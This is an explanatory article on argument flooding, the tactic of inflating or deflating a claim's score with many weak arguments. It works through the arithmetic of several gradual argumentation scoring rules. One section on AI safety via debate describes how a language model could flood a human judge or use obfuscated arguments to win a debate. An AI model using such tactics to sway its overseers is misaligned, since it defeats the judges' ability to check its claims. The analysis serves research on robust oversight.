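# Argument flooding: how debaters can inflate cumulative strength scores with many weak arguments

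## How does a debate get a score, and what does it mean to flood it?

Argument flooding is the tactic of adding many weak arguments to a debate to move the score of a claim. Computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies arguments and the conflicts between them, offers methods for calculating such scores. These methods give every argument a number, follow the links that show which arguments count for or against which others, and return a number for the claim in dispute. Potyka and Booth, in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, mention product recommendation, review summarising and the explanation of neural networks among the applications. They also describe a weakness in a whole class of these methods: enough very weak arguments can move another argument's score almost to the top or bottom of the scale.

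### From accept-or-reject to graded scores

Most of this work builds on *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung treated each argument as a point in a network and considered only which arguments attack which, not their wording or quality. In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war dispute who is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with one that does not recognise it. The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other, and if the exchange stops there, neither side has won. Then the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist government. This attacks the reply, and nobody answers it.

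To reach a verdict, Dung looks for sets of arguments that are free of internal conflict and can defend themselves. A set defends itself if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. The first speaker's two arguments form such a set. The reply belongs to no such set because no argument on its side attacks the charge of terrorism, so the speaker who has the last word wins.

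Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005), in *Graduality in Argumentation*, objected that this only sorts arguments into those that are in an acceptable set and those that are not. Amgoud and Ben-Naim, in *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks*, pointed out that under Dung's evaluation one successful attack has the same effect as any number of them. They thought this reasonable for logic, where one contradiction is fatal, but much less so for decisions. Suppose a doctor recommends surgery for a patient with cancer, and a colleague objects that surgery rarely helps in such cases. The objection weakens the recommendation, but the doctor may still operate, since a small chance is better than none. The number of objections can matter too. If a seller praises a car for its power and the buyer then hears that the engine breaks down early, that the airbags are unreliable and that a spare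 part is very expensive, each objection lowers the buyer's confidence further. Amgoud and Ben-Naim wanted attacks to weaken their target without defeating it outright, and more attacks to weaken it more.

Counting attackers in this way makes flooding possible, but the older evaluation was also vulnerable to large numbers of arguments. Dung's graph doesn't record how strong an argument is, so even a weak attacker, if unanswered, is enough to keep a claim out of every acceptable set. A debater who raises a thousand poor objections needs only one of them to go unanswered.

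Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022), in *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, note that researchers promoted graded scores for online debates from the beginning, and that Dung's all-or-nothing sets may be too coarse for a debate platform. Leite and Martins, in *Social Abstract Argumentation*, added voting to Dung's graph so that it could serve social networks. Eğilmez, Martins and Leite, in *Extending social abstract argumentation with votes on attacks*, explained that the result had to be a matter of degree because, when thousands of people vote, an outcome with only two or three possible values misrepresents many of them.

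Eğilmez and colleagues also considered trolls. In their example, users debate whether governments should ban smoking. The claim that governments should ban it has 70 votes for and 70 against, so it starts at 0.5. Somebody then posts "I like turtles" as an attack on the claim. Nineteen out of twenty voters agree with the post, which gives it a value of 0.95, and the original voting system lowers the claim to 0.02. Without this attack, the same formula would have left the claim at about 0.39. They proposed letting people vote on the attack separately from the argument, so that voters can agree with the post and still reject it as irrelevant. Here a single popular but irrelevant argument lowers the score, whereas a flood uses many arguments that nobody rates highly.

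### The arithmetic in two steps

An argument graph is a set of arguments with links showing which arguments attack or support which others. Every argument has a base score, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the argument is before considering its attackers and supporters. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) mentions votes and search results as possible sources for base scores. An argument's strength is its final score, after considering its attackers and supporters. A scoring rule, technically called a gradual semantics, computes strengths from a graph and its base scores.

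Most scoring rules work in two steps, aggregation and influence. Aggregation combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number, which is positive if the supporters are stronger overall and negative if the attackers are. Influence then raises or lowers the argument's base score according to that number. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex split the calculation this way for graphs that contain only attacks. Mossakowski and Neuhaus later showed that the published rules for graphs with both attacks and supports have the same form, so one can change either step and keep the other.

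A small case can be done by hand. Take a claim with base score 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.4. Aggregation gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The simplest thing to do next would be to add this to the base score, and Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, do just that in their examples so that readers can check the sums. The claim would stand at 0.9. But take the attacker away and it would stand at 1.3, which is off the scale. An influence function has to prevent this. The linear one, which Potyka and Booth list among the common choices, treats the aggregate as a share of the distance still to go. With base score *b* and aggregate *a*, between −1 and 1:

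- if *a* is positive, strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *a*
- if *a* is negative, strength = *b* + *b* × *a*

The claim starts 0.5 below the maximum and gains 40% of that distance, or 0.2, so its strength is 0.7. If the supporter and the attacker swap roles, the aggregate becomes −0.4, and the claim loses 40% of its distance to zero, which leaves it at 0.3.

The attacker's strength of 0.4 may itself come from an earlier exchange. If its base score was 0.8 and an argument of strength 0.5 attacked it, the same formula gives 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Without that rebuttal, supporter and attacker would have cancelled out at 0.8 each and the claim would have stayed at 0.5. The rebuttal therefore indirectly raises the claim's score by 0.2. In a larger graph, the calculation follows the same order, from the arguments that nothing attacks or supports down to the main claim. Graphs in which arguments attack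 each other in a circle have no such starting point, so a program has to repeat the two steps until the numbers stop changing. Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that under rules that add up strengths, there are always some graphs on which the numbers never stop changing.

Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, model a debate as a series of graphs, each of which may add arguments to the previous one. They set a threshold that a claim's strength must reach for the claim to count as credible. The threshold depends on the application. A claim can cross it several times as arguments are added, and its strength in the last graph may differ greatly from its strength in the first. A debater who wants a particular verdict therefore only needs to get the claim's strength onto the right side of the threshold. If the threshold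 is 0.6, lowering the strength from 0.7 to 0.59 works as well as lowering it to zero.

### What counts as flooding

Flooding means adding many weak arguments to move a claim's score. A flooder does this on purpose, but Potyka and Booth give an example where the same effect is unintended. If a great many film reviewers say the acting was okay, a rule that keeps adding up small contributions will produce the verdict that the acting was superb.

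Each argument in a flood can be true and relevant and still deserve very little weight. It does need a strength above zero, because the usual aggregation functions ignore arguments of strength zero. This requirement is easy to meet, since people and programs that rate arguments may well avoid rating one as completely worthless, and some designs forbid it. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues, for instance, built a voting formula under which no argument can fall to zero, partly as a safeguard against trolls. In their set-up, an argument that every participant votes down keeps a weight of 0.07. This stops trolls from voting good arguments down to zero, but it also guarantees a little weight to each bad argument.

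Flooding is easy to confuse with repetition. Someone who says that a car's engine fails early, that its motor does not last and that its power unit is short-lived has given one reason in three wordings, and a reader who notices this can strike out two of them. The reader cannot shorten a list of complaints about the engine, the airbags, the price of spare parts and the shape of the cup holders in the same way, because those are separate reasons. Real floods will often contain both separate reasons and reworded ones, if only because new wordings are easier to find than new reasons.

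A very long argument enters the graph as a single argument with a single base score, unless the person or program drawing the graph splits it. Its length may impress whoever sets that score, but the scoring rules that Mossakowski and Neuhaus study disregard the internal structure of arguments, so twenty pages and one line have the same effect if their base scores are equal. If a program cuts a twenty-paragraph speech into twenty arguments, each paragraph counts separately with its own base score, and the speaker may have written the speech with that in mind.

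Flooding differs from another tactic that worries researchers on AI oversight, the obfuscated argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dishonest argument that one debater can produce efficiently and the other cannot efficiently refute. A single obfuscated argument is hard to answer, whereas a flood can consist entirely of points that any competent opponent could answer in a minute. It succeeds because the opponent doesn't have time to answer them all.

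The human precedent is the "Gish gallop". *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) gave this name to debates in which creationists such as Duane Gish could talk for 45 minutes or an hour and make more errors than any opponent had time to correct. Each error took one sentence to state and far longer to correct, so even after several good answers the audience remembered the unanswered points.

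### AI debate and the price of an argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The authors hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In their example, the systems debate where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument instead of listing everything about beaches and temperatures, and a system can win by exposing one flawed argument even if its opponent has made several. Irving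 and colleagues recognised that this is a problem when a strong case consists of many weak pieces of evidence, and suggested that debaters then state their confidence in each piece. Later experiments have been encouraging for human judges but less so for AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports effects on weaker AI judges that range from significant improvement to a decline in accuracy.

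Irving and colleagues' judge does not add up strengths, and their limit on the number of statements prevents flooding. Without that limit, or when a scoring rule decides the verdict, the central issue becomes how much work it takes to write and check arguments. A language model can write a thousand arguments with almost no effort, but at one minute each, a human judge would need nearly seventeen hours to check them. An opponent who wants to answer them all has to produce a thousand replies, which the judge must also read. Gish had to say every sentence aloud and stop when the hour was up. Computing the final score is easy, but first a person or another program has to decide what each argument attacks or supports and how good it is. Careless work at that stage helps the flooder, who needs only a small positive number for each argument.

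How much a flood achieves depends on the scoring rule. To compare the rules, suppose a claim has base score 0.5, strong arguments have strength 0.8 and weak ones have strength 0.05. Under linear influence, a claim with one strong supporter has strength 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If an opponent who has only weak arguments adds one attacker, the aggregate drops to 0.75 and the claim's strength to 0.875, a loss of only 0.025.

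Potyka and Booth describe three aggregation functions. One adds up the strengths on each side, one multiplies together one minus each argument's strength (0.95 for a weak argument, 0.2 for a strong one), and one keeps only the strongest argument on each side. With a single argument per side, all three return 0.75, so the choice between them hardly matters yet. Their results differ from the second weak attacker onward, and by the hundredth they disagree on whether the claim ends up above or below its base score.

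## How many weak arguments does it take to match a strong one?

A scoring rule's break-even number is the number of weak arguments needed to match the effect of a given strong argument. Under some rules it is 1, under others it is in the thousands, and under a few no number is enough. The break-even number depends on how the rule settles conflicts between the number of attackers and their quality.

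In *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, Doder, Amgoud and Vesic illustrate the conflict with a choice between two houses. The first house faces three objections, each with two replies. For example, one objection is that the house is far from the school, and the replies are that there is a metro station just in front of the house and that the neighbourhood has another school. The second house faces only one objection, that it is very expensive, but this objection is more serious and nobody answers it.

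### Number, quality or an exchange rate

Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues defined three policies for such cases in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*. Each compares two claims with the same base score.

- **Cardinality precedence:** the claim with more attackers always ends up weaker, however feeble those attackers are. Only attackers of strength zero don't count.
- **Quality precedence:** if one claim has an attacker stronger than every attacker of the other claim, it always ends up weaker, however many attackers the other has.
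- **Compensation:** several weak attackers can make up for a stronger one, so that the two claims come out equal.

The first two policies apply only if the claim that should rank higher has a strength above zero, since no strength can be below zero. No rule can follow both policies, because they conflict when one claim has a single strong attacker and another has two weak ones. Cardinality precedence ranks the first claim higher, while quality precedence ranks the second higher.

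Amgoud and colleagues thought each policy had its uses. In a debate about the best YouTuber, a typical argument against one candidate is that some viewer follows a rival instead. The argument is better if the viewer is a celebrity, but counting such arguments works well because people value YouTubers with many followers. The opposite policy suits questions that require expertise. If a Fields medallist asserts something about mathematics and three students deny it, most people will believe the medallist.

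Compensation suits decisions with several criteria. In *Ranking Arguments With Compensation-Based Semantics*, Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2016) describe a case where three criteria each matter less than a fourth but together matter exactly as much. Three objections based on the lesser criteria should then count as much as one based on the fourth. Amgoud and colleagues add that no policy is best in general.

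A rule can formally satisfy compensation and still be immune to flooding. Doder and colleagues define compensation as the failure of both other policies, while Amgoud and colleagues require only that quantity and quality tie in at least one case. One older rule, designed for arguments whose sources differ in trustworthiness, meets both definitions. For a claim with no supporters, it returns the lower of the base score and one minus the strength of the strongest attacker. A claim with a base score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whether it has two attackers of strength 0.2 or one of strength 0.3. This counts as a tie between quantity and quality, but only because neither set of attackers lowers the score. A hundred attackers of strength 0.05 wouldn't lower it either. Doder and colleagues proved that this rule has no fixed exchange rate between weak and strong attackers.

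A rule's vulnerability to flooding therefore depends on whether it is a counting rule, meaning that further weak arguments keep changing the result, and on how many weak arguments it takes to match a strong one.

### Two formulas for attacks

The weighted h-categoriser is among the simplest counting rules. Amgoud and colleagues adapted it from a formula that Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter published in 2001. With *w* for the claim's base score, it is:

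strength = *w* / (1 + sum of the attackers' strengths)

The simplified card-based rule, whose name is short for "cardinality", replaces the sum with a headcount:

strength = *w* / (1 + number of attackers)

In the example of the houses, suppose that every argument has base score 1. Under the h-categoriser, each objection to the first house has two replies of strength 1 and falls to 1/3. The three objections add up to 1, so the first house gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The second house has one objection of strength 1 and also gets 0.5. The card-based rule counts every attacker whose base score is above zero, so it gives the first house 1/4 and the second 1/2. A rule that considers only the strongest attacker ranks the first house above the second.

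In the earlier comparison, the claim has a base score of 0.5, strong arguments have strength 0.8 and weak ones have strength 0.05. Under the h-categoriser, one strong attacker lowers the claim's score to 0.5/1.8, or 0.278. Sixteen weak attackers have the same effect because their strengths also add up to 0.8, and a hundred lower the score to 0.083. Under the simplified card-based rule, a single attacker halves the score to 0.25 whether it is strong or weak, so one weak attacker is enough to match a strong one, and two do more damage.

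The original card-based rule is slightly more discriminating because it also adds the attackers' average strength to the denominator. The average can separate two groups of equal size, but it can never make up for an extra attacker because it cannot exceed 1. Oren and Yun (2022), in *Inferring Attack Relations for Gradual Semantics*, apply the rule to an argument that some week-old tomatoes may be rotten, with base score 0.9. Its two attackers are that the tomatoes were in the fridge and that a friend ate one and it tasted fine. The argument falls to 0.421 under the h-categoriser and to 0.258 under the card-based rule, so the choice of formula makes a difference of 0.16 even with only two attackers.

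### A setting for the exchange rate

Amgoud and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the designer of a scoring rule should be able to choose the exchange rate. Doder and colleagues developed this into a family of rules with one parameter, α, which can be any positive number:

strength = *w* / (1 + (sum of the attackers' strengths, each raised to the power α)^min(1, 1/α))

The break-even number follows in a few lines. Suppose one claim has *n* attackers of strength ε and another claim with the same base score has a single attacker of strength *d*. The attackers contribute *n*ε^α to the sum in the first case and *d*^α in the second. The formula then treats both totals alike: it raises them to the same positive exponent, adds 1 and divides *w* by the result. The claims therefore end up equal exactly when *n*ε^α = *d*^α, which gives

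*n* = (*d*/ε)^α

A strong argument of 0.8 is 16 times as strong as a weak one of 0.05, so the break-even number is 16^α. The table shows the results for the claim with base score 0.5.

| α | Break-even number | Strength after one strong attacker | Strength after 100 weak attackers | Weak attackers needed to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.264 | 0.021 | 18 |
| 1 (h-categoriser) | 16 | 0.278 | 0.083 | 80 |
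| 2 | 256 | 0.278 | 0.333 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.278 | 0.406 | 512,000 |

When α is at least 1, raising it greatly increases the number of weak attackers needed to match a strong one, without weakening a lone strong attacker. But enough weak attackers will still succeed, because for any fixed α the total grows without limit as attackers are added.

The exponent min(1, 1/α) cancels out of the break-even number, but it affects the total when α is very large or close to zero. When α is large, the strongest attacker dominates the sum, and taking the root gives roughly that attacker's strength. When α is close to zero, every positive strength raised to the power α is close to 1, so the sum is close to the number of attackers. The exponent is then 1, so it doesn't change the sum. Doder and colleagues proved that the family approaches the simplified card-based rule as α goes to zero, and a rule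 that considers only the strongest attacker as α goes to infinity. Cardinality precedence therefore holds in the limit at zero, quality precedence in the limit at infinity, and compensation everywhere in between. The 2016 version used the exponent 1/α throughout, which would let any two attackers reduce a claim to almost nothing as α approached zero.

They also proved that every exchange rate has its own α. If *m* attackers all have strength *c*, and a smaller number *n* all have a higher strength *d*, exactly one value of α makes the two groups equally damaging. By the derivation above, that value is α = ln(*m*/*n*) / ln(*d*/*c*). If the strengths within each group vary, a suitable α still exists as long as the smaller group contains the strongest attacker. The h-categoriser, by contrast, has only one rate, and two groups are equal under it exactly when their strengths have the same sum.

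Suppose a designer decides that 50 weak arguments should equal one strong one. The formula gives α = ln 50 / ln 16, or about 1.41. With this α, it takes about 480 arguments of strength 0.01 to match the strong one, while three of strength 0.4 outweigh it. The designer can't adjust one of these rates without changing the others. Changing α also changes some rankings, since Doder and colleagues showed that any two different values of α rank arguments differently on at least one graph.

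For a given α, the break-even number depends only on the ratio between the strengths, so it is sensitive to how people or programs rate weak arguments. If a careless rater gives each weak argument 0.1 instead of 0.05, the break-even number drops from 16 to 8 at α = 1, from 256 to 64 at α = 2, and from 4,096 to 512 at α = 3. When α is high, a flooder therefore has more reason to improve each argument a little, or to find a more generous rater, than to write more arguments.

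### Rules with support as well as attack

The formulas so far can only lower a claim's score. Most scoring rules for debates also handle support, and four of them recur in the literature. As before, *b* is the claim's base score. *E* is the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths, and *e* is the constant, about 2.718.

**DF-QuAD**, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", does not use *E*. It first computes a total for each side:

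total = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₙ)

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the strengths of the arguments on that side. It then subtracts the attackers' total from the supporters' total and applies linear influence to the difference, which moves the claim by that share of its distance to 1 or 0.

**Quadratic energy** moves the claim a fraction *E*²/(1 + *E*²) of the way towards 1 or 0:

- if *E* is positive, strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *E*²/(1 + *E*²)
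- if *E* is negative, strength = *b* − *b* × *E*²/(1 + *E*²)

The **Euler-based** rule is

strength = 1 − (1 − *b*²) / (1 + *b* × *e*^*E*)

The **MLP-based** rule takes its name from the multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network. It is easiest to state in terms of odds. A base score *b* corresponds to odds of *b* to 1 − *b*. The rule multiplies these odds by *e*^*E* and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1:

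strength = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)) + *E*))

A weak supporter of strength 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 1.05. A hundred of them turn even odds into 148 to 1.

The next table applies all four rules to the claim with base score 0.5. Each column heading lists all the claim's attackers and supporters for that case.

| Rule | One strong supporter | 16 weak supporters | 100 weak supporters | 100 weak attackers | One strong supporter and 100 weak attackers | Weak supporters needed to reach 0.9 |
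|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.900 | 0.780 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.403 | 32 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 40 |
| Euler-based | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.990 | 0.253 | 0.256 | 52 |
| MLP-based | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 44 |

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that existing rules often give divergent or counterintuitive results even on simple graphs without cycles. The graphs in this table are very simple, yet a hundred weak attackers leave the claim at 0.003 under one rule and 0.253 under another. Under all four rules, however, a hundred weak supporters make an undecided claim almost certain.

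### Why three of the rules share a break-even number

Quadratic energy, the Euler-based rule and the MLP-based rule all start by adding up strengths. Sixteen weak supporters and one strong supporter both give *E* = 0.8. The influence function uses this total to calculate how far the score moves, so the result is the same in both cases. The break-even number is therefore 16 for all three, as it is for the h-categoriser.

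So a designer who wants to change how many weak arguments match a strong one has to change the aggregation step. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, gives quadratic energy a setting that divides *E* by a constant, which keeps scores closer to their base scores. With a constant of 5, a hundred weak supporters raise the claim to 0.75 instead of 0.981. But one strong supporter now raises it only to 0.512, and sixteen weak ones still match that. A second setting replaces the squares in the formula with a higher power, which reduces the effect of totals below 1 and increases the effect of totals above 1. This would penalise a single honest argument, whose strength cannot exceed 1, and favour a flood whose total is above 1.

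Testing quadratic energy with only one or two weak arguments is also misleading. The first weak supporter raises the claim's score by 0.001, because squaring 0.05 gives only 0.0025. The twelfth raises it by 0.016, about thirteen times as much. After that, the gains shrink.

### DF-QuAD charges twice as much

Under DF-QuAD, if nothing attacks the claim, each supporter closes a share of the remaining distance to 1 equal to its own strength. A weak supporter closes 5%, so after 16 of them 44% of the initial distance is left and the claim's score is 0.78. One strong supporter closes 80% of the initial distance, leaving 20%. Matching that with *n* weak supporters requires 0.95^*n* to be at most 0.2, so *n* must be at least 31.4. The flooder therefore needs 32 weak arguments, twice as many as under the other three rules.

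Under DF-QuAD, the number of weak supporters needed rises steeply for very strong arguments. Matching one argument of strength 0.99 takes 90 weak supporters, compared with 20 under a rule that adds up strengths, and no finite number can match an argument of strength 1. *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* (Rago, Čyras and Toni) shows that an argument of maximum strength immediately brings its side's total to 1, so further arguments on that side add nothing. This is also why *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), which calls DF-QuAD and quadratic energy two of the most popular rules, attributes strict monotonicity only to quadratic energy. Strict monotonicity means that an additional argument of positive strength always makes a difference.

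Below maximum strength, however, DF-QuAD's aggregate rises as supporters are added. Two supporters of strength 0.05 give a total of 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0975, nearly twice the strength of either, and a hundred give 0.994. These totals contradict Potyka and Booth's statement that the aggregate can never exceed the strength of the strongest supporter, which is true when there is only one supporter.

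A flood can have a large effect even under a rule with a high break-even number. DF-QuAD has the highest break-even number of the four rules, yet it needs the fewest weak supporters to lift the claim to 0.9, because it responds strongly to arguments of every kind. One strong supporter alone takes the claim to 0.9 under DF-QuAD, but only to 0.645 under the Euler-based rule. If an application accepts claims above a fixed threshold, the number of weak arguments needed to cross it matters more than the break-even number. To get past 0.7, a flooder needs 10 weak supporters under DF-QuAD, 17 under quadratic energy or the MLP-based rule, and 22 under the Euler-based rule.

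DF-QuAD offers some protection when the other side has a good argument. With one supporter of strength 0.8, no number of attackers can bring the difference between the two totals below 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the claim never falls below 0.4. If the threshold is 0.5, however, the thirty-second weak attacker is still enough to reverse the verdict. Under quadratic energy and the MLP-based rule, the strong supporter hardly helps, and a hundred weak attackers push the claim below 0.03. With linear influence, a rule that keeps only the strongest argument on each side would leave the claim at 0.875.

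### A limit on attack but not on support

Only the Euler-based rule, of the four, leaves the claim well above zero after a hundred weak attackers. As attackers accumulate, *e*^*E* shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches 1 − (1 − *b*²), which is *b*². A claim with base score 0.5 can therefore never fall below 0.25. Supporters can push the strength towards 1 without a similar limit. Potyka objects to this asymmetry between attack and support, and designed quadratic energy without it.

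The limit protects claims that start high much better than claims that start low. A claim with base score 0.9 cannot fall below 0.81, so it would pass a threshold of 0.8 however many objections a flooder wrote, while a claim with base score 0.1 can lose nine tenths of its strength. The limit applies to good objections too, so a hundred attackers of strength 0.8 couldn't push the claim at 0.5 below 0.25. Sixteen weak attackers still do exactly as much damage to that claim as one strong attacker, lowering it to 0.388, and fourteen are enough to bring it below a threshold of 0.4.

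A flooder can also avoid the limit by supporting their own claim instead of attacking their rival's. Suppose two debaters defend rival answers, and each debater's claim starts at 0.5. A hundred weak arguments attacking the rival's claim would lower it to 0.253, while the same number supporting the debater's own claim would raise it to 0.990.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2017) introduced the Euler-based rule to prevent a different problem, which they call a big jump, where a single strong supporter makes a very weak argument very strong. *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018) gives the example of two Italian restaurants. One serves good food, and somebody concludes that the other must too. This is a poor argument, with a base score of perhaps 0.1. Somebody else then adds that both restaurants use the same products. Even if this is certainly true, the conclusion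 remains doubtful, because the restaurants may have different chefs. Under DF-QuAD, a supporter of strength 0.99 would raise the argument from 0.1 to 0.991.

Their remedy is a principle called inertia, under which one new supporter can raise a score by at most half of its remaining distance to 1. They state that it limits only the effect of a single supporter, not the combined effect of several. The 2018 version of their rule satisfies inertia. It uses 2^*E* in place of *e*^*E*, so its scores move more slowly. The claim that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.599 after 16 weak supporters and 0.956 after a hundred. After a hundred weak attackers, it falls to 0.262. The argument about the restaurants rises only to 0.174 with its one excellent supporter, but 130 supporters of strength 0.05 would raise it to 0.9.

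## Which scoring rules resist flooding, and what do they give up?

A scoring rule can resist flooding by ignoring every argument except the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter. Under such a non-counting rule, a hundred weak arguments on one side have no more effect than the strongest of them, but additional good arguments also get no credit. Several proposals try to give them some credit while still resisting flooding.

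### Only the strongest argument on each side

For graphs that contain only attacks, the standard non-counting rule is the max-based rule. Doder and colleagues' family of rules approaches it as α grows:

strength = *w* / (1 + strength of the strongest attacker)

A claim with base score 0.5 falls to 0.476 after one attacker of strength 0.05 and stays there after a hundred such attackers. One attacker of strength 0.8 lowers it to 0.278, the same score it gets under the h-categoriser.

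Top aggregation extends the idea to graphs with both attacks and supports:

aggregate = strength of the strongest supporter − strength of the strongest attacker

An empty side counts as zero. Potyka gives the formula in this form. The version in Potyka and Booth picks the weakest argument on each side, but this must be a slip, because their explanation matches the formula above. Top aggregation always returns a number between −1 and 1, so it works with linear influence. The table compares this combination with two counting rules, for a claim that starts at 0.5 and has no attackers.

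| Supporters | Top aggregation, linear influence | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of strength 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.501 |
| 100 of strength 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| One of strength 0.61 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.636 |
| 100 of strength 0.60 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last two rows show what top aggregation gives up. A hundred supporters of strength 0.60 count for slightly less than a single one of 0.61, even if they are all independent. This is hard to defend when the arguments are pieces of evidence. Suppose witnesses report on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both answers were equally likely at the start, two witnesses who agree make their answer 69% likely, and ten who agree make it 98% likely. One witness who is right 61% of the time makes an answer 61% likely. Top aggregation ignores this kind of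 support, called corroboration, in which several independent arguments together deserve more weight than any one of them.

The same loss occurs with attacks. In an example by Potyka, a claim and all its attackers have a base score of 0.9. Under quadratic energy, one attacker lowers the claim to 0.498, ten lower it to 0.012 and a hundred lower it to 0.001. If top aggregation replaces the sum and the influence function stays the same, the claim falls to 0.498 in all three cases.

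Under non-counting rules, a debater can still gain from volume when raters make mistakes. Suppose a rater mistakes one weak argument in fifty for a strong one. A debater who submits one weak argument has a 2% chance of a high rating. If the mistakes are independent, a debater who submits a hundred has an 87% chance of at least one high rating, which is enough to produce a strong supporter or attacker. The guarantee that a hundred weak arguments do no more than one therefore holds only if all hundred are rated weak.

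### When should evidence overturn a base score?

Potyka (2019), in *Open-mindedness of gradual argumentation semantics*, analysed nine scoring rules for open-mindedness, a property in tension with this kind of resistance. An open-minded rule can move away from the initial belief in a claim if other arguments give sufficient evidence against it. The usual definition requires that enough strong attackers can push any claim's score arbitrarily close to 0, and enough strong supporters can push it arbitrarily close to 1.

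Criminal trials show why one might want this. A court that presumes innocence might give the claim that the defendant is guilty a base score of 0.02, but it must still be able to convict. Under quadratic energy, three supporters of strength 1 raise the claim to 0.902. Mossakowski and Neuhaus instead combined top aggregation with the Euler-based influence function. Under their rule, scores always settle, even when arguments attack each other in a circle. But Potyka proved that the rule can never move a score by more than 0.25, and in the trial no amount of evidence can raise the claim of guilt above 0.052.

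Open-mindedness also matters when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a doctor gives a diagnosis of influenza a base score of 0.9, and a high fever supports it with strength 0.9. Laboratory results then count against it, each with strength 1. Under DF-QuAD, the fever keeps support minus opposition from falling below −0.1, so the diagnosis stays at 0.81 however many results arrive. Top aggregation with linear influence gives the same score. Under quadratic energy, ten such results lower the score to 0.011.

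Whether DF-QuAD counts as open-minded depends on the definition. Potyka's original definition requires only that the influence function can reach both ends of the scale. DF-QuAD meets it, since a single full-strength attacker takes any claim with no supporters to 0. Potyka and Booth require that additional full-strength arguments prevail whatever attackers and supporters the claim already has. DF-QuAD fails this requirement, as the influenza example illustrates. *Explainable and Computationally Efficient Decision Making with Quantitative Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) gives a starker case, in which a claim with base score 0.5 has both an attacker and a supporter of strength 1, and further arguments on either side leave it at 0.5.

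Quadratic energy satisfies both versions. The MLP-based rule satisfies them for every base score except 0 and 1. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Gradual Argumentation Frameworks (Including Proof Appendix)* (2020) explains that these two scores can never change under that rule. Flooding therefore can't affect a claim that starts at 0 or 1, but neither can any evidence.

Open-mindedness is defined only in terms of strong arguments, but these rules satisfy it by adding up strengths, so many weak arguments can have the same effect as a few strong ones. In the trial, sixty pieces of gossip with strength 0.05 each have the same total as three pieces of conclusive evidence, so they also raise the claim of guilt to 0.902. Potyka and Booth make this objection to the open-minded rules that existed before theirs.

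Potyka and Booth were thinking partly of truth discovery, the task of working out which sources to trust when they contradict each other. In their example, four sources make conflicting claims about where and when somebody was born. Each source starts with a score of 0.5 and each claim with 0. Trustworthy sources strengthen the claims they make, and believable claims strengthen their sources in turn. Potyka and Booth want the trustworthiness of a claim's supporters to limit how believable the claim can become. Quadratic energy sets no such limit. If a hundred sources with a trustworthiness of only 0.05 repeat a claim that starts at 0, the claim's score rises to 0.962, even if the claim doesn't strengthen its sources in return.

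### Absolute conservativeness and TAC

Potyka and Booth propose two properties that would rule this out. Both limit how far a claim can move from its base score, and both use the strongest argument on each side to set the limit. Let *S* be the strength of the strongest supporter and *A* the strength of the strongest attacker, with 0 for an empty side, and let *b* be the claim's base score as before. A scoring rule is absolutely conservative if, on every graph,

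min(*b*, 1 − *A*) ≤ strength ≤ max(*b*, *S*)

A claim can therefore never become stronger than both its base score and its best supporter. If the claim starts at 0.5, supporters of strength 0.05 cannot raise it, and supporters of strength 0.8 can raise it to at most 0.8. None of the four rules that recur in the literature meets this condition, absolute conservativeness, because each raises a claim with base score 0.5 when it has an unopposed supporter of strength 0.5.

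TAC, the first of Potyka and Booth's new rules, is absolutely conservative. It uses top aggregation, so its aggregate is *a* = *S* − *A*, and a new influence function:

- if *a* is negative, strength = min(*b*, 1 + *a*)
- otherwise, strength = max(*b*, *a*)

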